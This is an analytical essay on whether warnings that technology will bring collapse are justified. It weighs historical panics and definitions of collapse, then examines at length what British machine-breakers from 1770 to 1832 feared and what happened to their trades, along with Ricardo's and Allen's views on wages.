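# Are warnings of civilisational collapse from transformative technology justified?

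## What people have feared from new technology, and when a warning is justified

A transformative technology is one that changes how most people live and work, as steam power did. For more than two centuries people have warned that such technologies would ruin workers, corrupt minds, exhaust the earth or bring civilisation down. They have given these warnings about textile machinery, cheap novels, radio, bombing aircraft and nuclear weapons, and many now give them about artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period most of the world became much richer. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace how regularly technology has frightened people even though it is widely seen as the main source of economic progress.

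Pay alone is a poor guide to living standards, which include people's health, how long they live and the conditions they work in, as well as what they can consume. A real wage, meaning a wage adjusted for the cost of living, can rise while the working day gets longer and the workplace more dangerous, and Mokyr and colleagues report growing evidence that this happened in Britain before 1850. Some gains don't show up in wages either. Coal dirtied the air of industrial towns, but it also gave people warm houses and better-cooked food.

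### Four kinds of fear

Loss of livelihood is the fear that economists have studied most. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer wished never to see sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, are the famous case. The feared result is called technological unemployment, in which a new technology takes away people's work and no new jobs make up for their loss.

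Damage to minds and morals is a much older worry. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BCE, Socrates objects that writing will make learners forgetful, since they will rely on it and stop using their memories. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) points out that hardly anyone now says this about writing; people make the complaint about whatever is new. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives a twentieth-century example. The American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben calls such episodes technology panics, times when the general population worries intensely about one technology. In ordinary use, the term also implies that the alarm was out of proportion to the harm.

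A third fear is that industry will exhaust the food or materials it depends on. In 1860s Britain this was the "coal question", the fear that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end. The fear of pollution is similar, because pollution can exhaust the capacity of air, water and soil to absorb waste.

People have also feared physical destruction, by weapons or by accident. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that European civilisation would be "wiped out" by bombing aircraft in the next war.

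Baldwin and the coal pessimists predicted collapse, but Mortimer expected only that thousands of labourers would lose their jobs, and Preston that children would become nervous and eat and sleep badly. A fear about livelihoods could become a fear of collapse if the loss of work were widespread enough. The economist David Ricardo went some way towards this in 1821, when he wrote that machinery might make the population "redundant", but even he thought this a rather special case and expected demand for labour to recover in the long run. Mokyr and colleagues sort technological anxiety into fear of lost work, fear of moral harm (dehumanising factory labour, or a life with no work in it) and fear that progress will be too slow. None of these is a fear that civilisation will end, so a good history of worry about technology need hardly mention prophecies of collapse.

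The observation that people always panic about new technology proves less than it seems to. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) describes a cycle in which alarm over a new technology rises, peaks and fades as the public gets used to it. Its examples include printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro also fit two warnings about human survival into this cycle: the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 essay in *Wired*, about dangers to humanity from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and the present fear that AI could end humanity. "The tech apocalypse never arrives," they write. But nobody feared that the phonograph would end humanity. False alarms about novels and jazz show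 how easily parents and editors take fright, and they are almost no evidence about whether a weapon can destroy a country. The cycle also leaves out warnings that turn out to be right.

A sceptic can make a better argument by comparing warnings of collapse only with earlier warnings of collapse. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), leaves out fears about novels and jazz and lists only predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilisation through bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter (a collapse of harvests under smoke from burning cities), overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming. These predictions form a proper reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the odds of a new one. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of this type before the First World War, since worry about coal running out never spread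 far beyond intellectuals. The archaeologist Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, also thought that widespread fear of industrial collapse was recent. The record of popular alarm about collapse therefore covers about a century, much less than the record of alarm in general, which goes back to Plato.

### Collapse, extinction and hardship

ConservationBytes' *What does collapse mean and should we continue using the term* (2022) says that there are as many definitions of collapse as people asked. Later scholars most often start from Tainter's definition, that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had held that level, or been growing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so the break-up of Charlemagne's short-lived empire does not count. "Rapid"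 means within a few decades; anything slower is decline. The signs of lost complexity include less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade and a smaller territory under one government.

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, puts more weight on material loss. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a fairly rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the system's identity, which can lead to large increases in death and disease. His 2025 book on the fall of some 300 states defines it more briefly as the fragmentation of power systems, with losses in hierarchy, population density and energy capture (quoted in Stephen Riggins's review, *Goliath's Curse*, Peace Magazine, 2026).

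These definitions leave open whether collapse has to harm people. Kemp thinks that it often did not. In an interview with Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, he points to skeletons which show that people around the Mediterranean grew taller again after the western Roman Empire fell. Rome still collapsed by Tainter's definition. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* excludes harmless cases by defining collapse as a society's loss of the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. Warnings about technology concern harmful collapse, not a loss of hierarchy alone. For judging these warnings, civilisational collapse means a lasting, large-scale loss of population, political order and productive capacity together.

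The Second World War did not meet that standard. Palladium puts the dead at around seven per cent of Europe's people, and closer to forty per cent in the worst-hit regions, yet Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had passed their pre-war populations within about a decade. The Americas after 1492 did meet it, as epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population, according to an estimate cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), and the Aztec and Inca states fell to conquest. Any threshold between these cases is partly a matter of judgement. Kemp and colleagues reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of the world's people along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and they admit that the number is partly arbitrary.

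Extinction, the death of all human beings, is far harder to bring about than the collapse of civilisation. A catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine caused by smoke blocking sunlight; another team of modellers expects much less smoke and milder effects. Even under the worse estimate, about three billion people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A warning that such a war would end civilisation may therefore be right even if the war would not end the species.

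A new technology can cause hardship for one group without causing civilisation to collapse. Factories wiped out the trade of Britain's handloom weavers quite quickly after 1815, and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. This was a disaster for the weavers, but British output, population and government did not collapse.

### Three tests of a warning

Any of these warnings can be judged by whether the harm occurred, whether the stated probability was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and whether the action the warner called for was proportionate. People who argue about the record are often answering different questions, one about whether the harm occurred and the other about whether the probability was reasonable.

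It is often hard to check whether a predicted harm occurred, because the warning was too vague. T. A. Rickard, who wrote on the history of mining, feared in 1932 that civilisation would perish by its own weapons, but he named no weapon and no date. Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium, with some justification, that the most careful prophets speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can show them to be wrong. A prediction may also come partly true. Bombers did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo, as people had feared in 1932, but European civilisation survived. And sometimes, in what is called the preparedness paradox, people heed a warning and prevent the harm, which makes the person who gave the warning look mistaken.

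A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of a storm expects no storm on seven such days in ten, so one calm day does not refute her. Over several hundred forecasts, anyone can check whether storms came on about 30 per cent of those days. Nobody can run that check on warnings that civilisation will end, so readers have to judge the reasoning directly: what the warner knew and assumed, and whether better evidence was within reach. Wismayer recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, warned of a small but non-zero possibility that the first test, in 1945, would ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on earth. They were right to look into it beforehand, even though it did not happen. A warner who claims certainty, however, can be refuted by a single outcome. Baldwin said "as it will be", so Europe's survival proves him wrong, which it would not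 have done had he said one in five.

Whether a warning is proportionate depends on the chance that the danger is real (*p*), the loss that acting would prevent (*L*) and the burden of acting (*C*). Acting is worthwhile, on average, when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. A smoke alarm that sounds for burnt toast is working roughly as intended, because an alarm insensitive enough never to do so might also miss a fire. Suppose that leaving the house causes a family one unit of trouble and that staying in during a real fire causes a thousand. If one alarm in a hundred is real, the expected loss from staying is ten units, against one for leaving. The family should therefore go out every time, even though 99 alarms in a hundred will be false.

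The rule can also mislead in the other direction. If *L* is large enough, such as the loss of the whole human future, almost any *p* above zero seems to justify almost any sacrifice, so the estimate of *p* has to survive scrutiny on its own. *C* is easy to underestimate too, because a family that has gone outside for nothing ninety times may take the battery out of the alarm. The remedy can also create new dangers. Kemp and colleagues give the example of spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Spraying might improve the likely outcome, but if it ever stopped, abrupt and rapid warming would follow. The tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss that an average conceals, could be worse than the warming it was meant to prevent.

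When no one can sensibly estimate *p*, Kemp and colleagues argue for studying the worst cases closely and giving weight to how badly each policy could turn out. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that such cases deserve study, but that history also shows that overemphasising the likelihood of calamity carries risks. Both can be right, because researchers can study a disaster in detail without calling it probable.

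Sometimes a less drastic remedy can address the same fear. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, feared that records would put its members out of work and banned its members from recording. Grady and Castro relate that after a Senate hearing the union agreed to wind the ban down in return for royalties. This gave musicians a share of the new business and let everyone else go on buying records.

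### The two positions

People who distrust warnings of collapse can argue that every prediction that industrial technology was about to end civilisation has failed, including those from able people with elaborate models, and that luck does not explain it. The industry that caused each problem also supplied the means to fix it: wealthy countries required filters, scrubbers and waste treatment, and found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that food, metals and fuel are far more abundant today than when the forecasts of exhaustion appeared. Despite tanks and aircraft, the Second World War killed no larger a share of Europe's population than the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. Mass unemployment did not come either. Mokyr and colleagues explain that early machines could replace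 only a limited number of human activities, while they raised demand for others and opened new industries. Vaccines eradicated smallpox, far fewer infants died and most people learned to read, gains that even Kemp credits largely to the period since the Industrial Revolution. A government that had halted each feared technology would have lost these gains. Sceptics can also argue that a long run of confident predictions that failed should lower the odds anyone gives to the next one, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues about fears that technology will harm the mind.

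The opposing case is that surviving past technologies does not show that we will survive new ones. Before 1945 nobody had a weapon that could destroy a city in a moment, so the survival of earlier societies is not evidence that they would have handled one safely. Collapse needs to happen only once, and the historical record has a survivorship bias, because no one would be left to record an extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that anything able to cause extinction must have been either very improbable in the past or unprecedented. If it is unprecedented, we would expect a record without such disasters whether or not the danger is real. Earlier collapses were also local, and people elsewhere carried on. Kemp regards the present world as a single interconnected system whose collapse could be worse than any before it and perhaps permanent, and puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at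 between 20 and 50 per cent.

Kemp's range of 20 to 50 per cent deserves some suspicion. Riggins, reviewing the book for Peace Magazine, finds its chapters on the future the weakest, and suggests as one reason that past collapses are no guide to what comes next. If so, the history of fallen empires cannot support Kemp's range, and a century of failed prophecies cannot support a figure near zero either.

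Landau-Taylor, the sceptic, accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918 and will keep growing. Landau-Taylor also accepts that nobody can infer from this growth whether disaster is five years away or five hundred, so each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. The two sides still disagree about whether the ability to prevent and repair damage has grown as fast as the ability to cause it.

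## The machine-breakers of 1770 to 1832 and what happened to their work

Between 1768 and 1832 English workers broke spinning machines, knitting frames, cloth-finishing machines, power looms and threshing machines. They were afraid of losing their livelihoods, and historians can check trade by trade whether they did. Many economists and economic historians, including Mokyr, doubt that technology has ever caused unemployment that was both large and lasting. The best evidence against this view comes from hand spinning, where nearly all the workers were women and children.

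### The hand spinners

A hand spinner twisted wool, cotton or flax into yarn on a wheel, usually at home, and a merchant paid her by the piece. She could stop for the harvest and start again in winter, when there was often no other paid work. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of a 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people did this work around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. Spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming.

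Machines then removed almost all the labour from cotton spinning. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives 2,000 hours for Samuel Crompton's spinning mule in 1780 and 300 for the power-assisted mules of about 1795.

Crowds in Lancashire burned the first spinning jennies, small hand-driven machines with several spindles, in 1768 and 1769. Griffin writes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that people there soon grudgingly accepted the jennies, because the growing cotton trade gave work to those who had lost it. The bigger machines of the late 1770s provoked worse violence. During a crowd's first attack on the inventor Richard Arkwright's mill at Birkacre, gunfire killed two men and a third drowned. The crowd destroyed the mill on its second attempt. In Somerset, riots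 in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s.

The cotton spinners who complained to Parliament in 1780 did not object to every machine. They said that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the patent machines, which stood in factories, were "generally in the Hands of the Rich". A booklet from the same year proposed a tax on spinning machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax.

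The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, writing in 1919, believed the spinners' troubles were soon over, since weaving "offered employment to any surplus labor from spinning". Acemoglu and Johnson quote this view and largely accept it. Cheap yarn created work for weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving. But *The Industrial Revolution*, an early economic history, treats the failure of spinning as a wider and more serious evil than the weavers' distress.

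Britain kept no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get. The most important are the books that the farming writer Arthur Young published after touring England around 1770, Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797, and the replies that parishes sent to a royal commission on poor relief in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14 per cent had no work for women, 34 per cent had little or irregular work, and 19 per cent had seasonal work. Some parishes are counted in both of the last two groups.

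Schneider compared places that appear in both Young's account and the 1834 replies, because a comparison of the full national surveys could mislead if Young had visited busier places. Around 1770 more than 40 per cent of these places had spinning, and only one had little or irregular work for women. In 1834 none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.

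This evidence can't be used to calculate an unemployment rate, and machines were not the only cause of unemployment. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) notes that arable farms were also hiring less labour by then. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being prompted. The timing is also consistent with machines being a cause. Eden found only a handful of places short of work in 1797, and machines replaced cotton spinners before wool and flax spinners. An earlier working paper by Schneider, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first losses to the 1780s and finds that the effects lasted until at least the mid-1830s.

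Factory spinning could not make up the difference. In 1851 it employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Britain's population had more than doubled since 1770, so the percentages exaggerate the fall in the number of jobs. Even so, the number fell from 700,000, many of them part-time, to roughly 200,000 at most.

The new jobs were also often far from the old ones. Women had spun in villages all over Britain, but the first mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote valleys, and later ones clustered in northern towns. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so a farm labourer's family could not easily move to follow the work. Many owners took orphans from the parish instead. Factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what a hand spinner had typically earned, but few hand spinners could take factory jobs.

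The Hammonds were therefore probably right about the cotton districts, where a family that lost its spinning work could take up weaving. They were wrong about the low-wage farming counties, where the loss of women's earnings left many families dependent on one man's wage and often on parish relief.

### The Luddites

The Luddites of 1811 to 1816 took their name from an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Binfield (2004) describes them in *Writings of the Luddites* as mainly skilled textile workers who attacked machines that employers used to cut wages and make inferior goods. These were very hard years. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had closed foreign markets, the United States had shut its ports to British ships in 1809, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor.

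The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames that most of them rented. They accepted the knitting frame itself, which was about two centuries old, but objected to "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut and sewn from flat cloth made on wide frames. Cut-ups took less skill to make, so hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, could employ women and "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. The knitters also wanted their old piece rates back, and payment in money instead of goods.

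In early 1811 the frame-breakers disabled frames they objected to by removing the jack-wires, which, Griffin relates, they left in churches as security for the owners' good behaviour. When that failed they began smashing frames, at Arnold on 11 March. In November attackers forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell after gunfire had killed one of them. They broke the wide frames and the furniture but left the standard frames alone. They were not always so selective. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes an attack in January 1812 on five frames that were all working at full price.

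In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machine itself. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame could do the same job with a much less skilled operator. From February 1812, bands of croppers broke the frames in small workshops around Huddersfield, then attacked the large mills. At Rawfolds in April, the mill's owner, William Cartwright, and a guard of soldiers fired on them from behind stone defences and fatally wounded two. Later that month, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

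In Lancashire and Cheshire the machine-breakers targeted power looms, and attacks on mills overlapped with food riots and radical politics. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam-driven looms.

*'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) prints many of the Luddites' letters, most of which make a threat and set terms for avoiding it. One writer threatened George Rowbottom, a hosier, with the gallows unless the work he gave out was "full fashion full price and proper size". Another told Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, that he and his friends had meant to burn the factory but had held back because other "Industrious Masters" rented parts of the building. He gave Garside seven days to remove the machines.

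The workers had also appealed to Parliament. In 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for weavers, and in 1809 it repealed the old laws regulating the woollen trade. In 1812 the framework knitters collected signatures for a bill to regulate hosiery. A committee heard their case, but Parliament removed the bill's main provisions, and the Lords rejected it in July.

### How the state responded

The government sent thousands of troops to the disturbed counties, and magistrates paid spies and informers. The government also proposed to hang frame-breakers. An Act of 1788 already allowed courts to transport them to a penal colony for up to fourteen years. Ministers said this penalty had not worked, but Lord Grenville, who opposed the new bill, replied that no court had ever used it.

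The poet Lord Byron, just back from Nottinghamshire, made his first speech in the House of Lords against the bill. In the official record, UK Parliament's *HL Deb 27 February 1812 vol 21 cc964-79*, he calls the attacks outrages but says only absolute want could have driven honest men to them. He asks, "Is there not blood enough upon your penal code?" He thought the wide frames might not have harmed the workers when trade was good, and he blamed the war for the deeper distress.

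Lord Liverpool, for the government, argued that the terror of death would deter men whom lesser penalties had not. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, said that the rioters misunderstood their own interests, because improvements in machinery benefited them. The Earl of Lauderdale, who also had doubts about the bill, agreed with Eldon on this, saying that better machines soon increased the demand for labour. The Lords voted 32 to 17 against adjourning the debate, and the bill became law in March.

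The death penalty was a poor way to secure convictions. Informers had already told the town clerk of Nottingham that they would stop helping if their evidence could lead to a man's execution. Randall finds, however, that the threat of hanging, along with more soldiers, did change the mood in the East Midlands. Seventeen men were hanged in 1813.

Binfield argues that machinery cannot have been the Luddites' main grievance, because the attacks died down once the government lifted its trade restrictions, food became cheaper and some employers gave way on wages, though spies and soldiers also helped to end them. This is convincing for Nottinghamshire, where the quarrel was over rates and quality from the start. It is less convincing for the croppers, because better trade could ease their hunger but the shearing frames were still running in the fortified mills.

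### Why the handloom weavers' pay collapsed

Machines made yarn cheap, but it still had to be woven, and until the 1810s almost all weaving was done by hand at home. Handloom weavers had a golden age from about 1780 to 1800, when by some accounts they could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Allen, in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that this prosperity helped to destroy the trade, because the more a weaver earned, the more an employer could save by replacing him. Inventors could therefore make money even from a fairly inefficient power loom.

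Acemoglu and Johnson collect the figures for cotton:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly pay, in old pence | 240 | 99 |
| Average weekly pay in cotton factories, in old pence | 121 | 124 |
| Power looms | very few | 14,150 |

The handloom weavers' real wage fell by more than half in fourteen years. A parliamentary committee measured the same fall in terms of food. It calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy, and averaged the four amounts. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

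Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of this fall to the power loom, but their own figures suggest that it came too late to have started it. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were falling from 1800, when hardly anyone used a power loom. In 1813 there were 2,400 power looms in the country and 212,000 handloom weavers. By the mid-1820s one power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms. Even at that speed, the power looms of 1820 would have done the work of about 106,000 handlooms, fewer than half of those in use. That was serious competition, but it came twenty years after the fall began.

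Part of the explanation is that too many people took up weaving. It was easy to learn, needed little money and could be done at home. The number of cotton handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. *The Industrial Revolution* describes similar overcrowding in linen and silk, and dates the silk weavers' great difficulties from 1824, when Parliament repealed the laws that had protected their trade.

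War also hurt the weavers. In an 1808 handbill, which The National Archives reproduces, the weavers of Royton, near Manchester, had "no hesitation" in naming the war as the cause of their sufferings, and they did not mention machines. But weavers' position did not improve with peace, and between 1814 and 1819 the weekly earnings of a weaving family of six in Lancashire fell by half.

The power loom probably mattered most after 1820, when it removed any chance of recovery. Britain had at least 100,000 of them by 1833, and a handloom weaver's average pay was down to 75 pence a week in 1830. Yet some 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers remained in the early 1830s, many working fourteen to sixteen hours a day. Some preferred poverty at home to factory discipline, but many had little choice, since factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and no other local trade was booming.

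### The Swing riots

The last great wave of machine-breaking took place on farms. Farm labourers had spent the winter threshing, using a wooden flail in a barn to separate grain from its husk. This work supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one ten times. Farmers bought these machines in growing numbers after 1810.

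In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking and other disorder by 1832. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Bad weather, a poor harvest, low wages and news of revolution in France all played a part in the riots, so it is not obvious how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied this across 9,674 parishes in *Rage against the Machines*. Nobody had counted threshing machines at the time, so they searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually for farm sales, and added the machines listed in official farming surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine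 and 13.6 per cent elsewhere.

That gap does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them, which would hide part of the effect. Or something else, such as harsh landowners, might have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed what economists call an instrument, a factor that affected how likely farmers were to buy a machine but had no other connection with rioting.

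Differences in soil help show whether the machines caused riots. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils, so farmers there had less reason to buy one. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none, and riots were also about half as common on heavy soil. The clay was there long before the machines, and rioters could not change it. If it affected riots only through the machines, then the machines must have caused some of the riots.

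The "only" in that argument is doubtful, because wheat parishes might have been angrier for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth checked for this and found that soil had no clear relation to riots before 1830, spending on the poor, the mix of occupations or distance from the first riot. These results make other explanations less likely but do not rule them all out.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simple comparison links each extra machine to about 0.4 more riots, but the estimate based on soil is more than 6. At more than 6 riots each, the roughly 600 machines in the records would account for more riots than occurred. The likely reason is that most machines were never advertised. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had an advertisement for one, so each recorded machine probably represents several others.

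In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where labourers could more easily leave for other work, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive, because both rest on simple comparisons without the soil test.

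### What the protesters predicted

In the letters, songs and declarations that Randall quotes, Luddites predict or complain of the ruin of particular trades, and none predicts the end of civilisation. In one declaration, they accuse the Nottingham hosier Charles Lacy of reducing seven hundred workers to "poverty and misery" by making fraudulent lace. In one ballad, General Ludd confines his anger to wide frames and to men who cut the old prices. The farm labourers' concerns were just as local. In 1791 a farmer at Wimbledon offered to thresh his neighbours' corn by machine, and labourers muttered threats because they could see that they would lose work. Griffin lists the demands that accompanied machine-breaking in 1830: higher wages, lower tithes, religious and parliamentary reform and an end to workhouses.

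Some people in the Lancashire crowds wanted a revolution, but they hoped for a new government and did not expect machinery to bring society down. Warnings of general disaster came mostly from the machine-breakers' opponents. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, told Parliament in 1812 that continued frame-breaking would put the state in great danger. An Oldham magistrate warned that without more soldiers the army would have to "re-conquer" the district. Garside, the manufacturer who had received seven days' notice, believed that he faced the best-organised conspiracy the world had ever seen. These fears were understandable in wartime, but they were wrong. Political order held, and industrial output kept growing.

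The workers' narrower predictions were much more accurate. Hand spinning ceased to be a major source of work. The shearing frame destroyed the croppers' trade, and the power loom destroyed handloom weaving, which overcrowding and war had already weakened. Threshing machines took away most of the labourers' winter earnings. In parishes with a recorded machine, winter unemployment in 1834 was 7.6 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent elsewhere, while summer unemployment was the same. The framework knitters are a partial exception, since low prices and poor trade hurt them at least as much as the wide frame did.

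The machine-breakers' opponents made a serious argument, that machines also benefited people outside the trades they disrupted. A Manchester handbill of 1812, signed "An Old Weaver", compared machine-breakers to ferrymen who rioted over a new bridge that saved thousands of people time and money. The radical journalist William Cobbett told the Luddites in 1816 that money saved on wages in one trade would pay for wages in another. By 1831 he had changed his mind about threshing machines, and asked why a parish should keep men half-fed at useless work when they could be threshing. Whether or not British workers as a whole gained, the displaced workers, like the ferrymen, lost their living. Lauderdale had assured the Lords that new machinery raised the demand for labour "in a very short time", but more than fifty years after the spinners' complaint of 1780, half of the places that Schneider matched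 had little or irregular work for women.

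## Whether British workers gained or lost from machines, 1770 to 1870

The economist David Ricardo at first thought much as Lauderdale did. In December 1819 the House of Commons debated the mill owner Robert Owen's plan to relieve poverty by settling people in villages, where they would farm with spades instead of ploughs. Ricardo disliked the plan. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he told the House that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". He argued that machines might lead to too much cotton or cloth, but a manufacturer who could no longer sell these at a profit would put his money into something else.

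Ricardo changed his mind within two years. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he wrote that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

### Ricardo's example

Suppose a better machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. Some stocking makers will lose their jobs. Ricardo had argued that their employer, who still has his capital and wants a profit on it, would hire people to make something else. Ricardo now noticed that the capital might survive in a form that could not pay anyone's wages.

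Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages each year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 of profit for the owner to spend on himself. One year he sets half the workers to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of goods. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods and has £5,500 left for wages. The buildings and tools, the machine and the wage money still add up to £20,000, so he has no reason to regret the machine as long as it keeps up his profit. But the money available for wages has fallen from £13,000 to £5,500.

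The example is odd because the improved machinery halves the output of goods. Ricardo accepted that everyone could gain if output did not fall, and British output was growing. A shorter example in the same chapter fits the period better. A farmer with a hundred men finds that the food of fifty would feed horses that do more work than those men. The farm can then produce more than before, while the fifty men have no work. Threshing machines had much the same effect on winter work.

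*J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) names Malthus, Torrens, Senior, Ellis and McCulloch as opponents of the new chapter. McCulloch held to the "compensation theory" that the market finds new work for people whom machines displace. Ricardo himself did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions arrived gradually and mostly used newly saved capital, and that higher profits would lead to more saving and so to more hiring. He also thought that if Britain refused machines, capital would go abroad and employ no British workers.

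Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of the handloom weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery, though they concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed it. The dates fit only loosely. Ricardo told Parliament in March 1819 that wages were too low to support the labouring classes. In August the authorities used force to break up a huge reform meeting in Manchester, the Peterloo Massacre, which was plainly linked to the weavers' grievances. Yet Ricardo was still defending machinery in December.

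### How output can rise without pay

When a machine takes over part of a job, the employer immediately needs fewer people for the same output, which economists call displacement. Demand for labour can then rise again because the product becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it. The trade may need more people for the jobs that machines can't do, as weaving did when yarn became cheap. Customers can also spend the money they save on other things. But clothing was a small part of most families' spending, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that cheap cloth therefore did little for other trades in the early nineteenth century.

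Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks help workers more reliably because they raise the demand for labour directly. A railway needs drivers, signalmen and clerks, and industries that use complicated machines need people to design and repair them. Acemoglu and Johnson find few of these jobs before the railways of the 1830s, and think they became widespread only after about 1850.

A machine can make workers much more productive on average without raising their pay. Suppose ten people in a weaving shed make 100 yards of cloth a day, and nine would make 92. Average output is ten yards, and the tenth worker adds eight. The owner then installs looms with which ten people make 200 yards and nine make 198. Average output has doubled, but the tenth worker now adds only two yards, and the owner won't pay her more than those two yards are worth. He has little reason to pay the other nine more, because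 he could replace any of them with someone looking for work. The amount the last worker adds is called the marginal product of labour, and in a competitive market its value sets the wage.

The owner of such looms is making large profits, however, and will want more looms, each of which needs some labour. Pay should eventually catch up with average output if employers can keep raising capital at the same cost, but this may take a long time if capital is scarce and becomes more expensive.

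Pay also depends on workers' bargaining power. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from combining to bargain over wages. Factory owners had an informal agreement not to hire people who had left another local employer, and the government did not enforce the law against them. Acemoglu and Johnson believe this imbalance helps explain why workers in cotton, the most inventive industry, got so little. Average weekly pay for cotton workers, including both factory hands and handloom weavers, fell from 200 old pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820. Even factory hands' real wages rose little from about 1820 until about 1850.

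Those figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because weak bargaining and a low marginal product would both hold wages down. They also don't show what happened to workers in general, since cotton was the fastest-changing industry in Britain and most people worked outside it.

### Allen and Engels' pause

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*, Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich "on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that Engels was broadly right about pay. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 per cent, while the average real wage rose only 12 per cent. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow.

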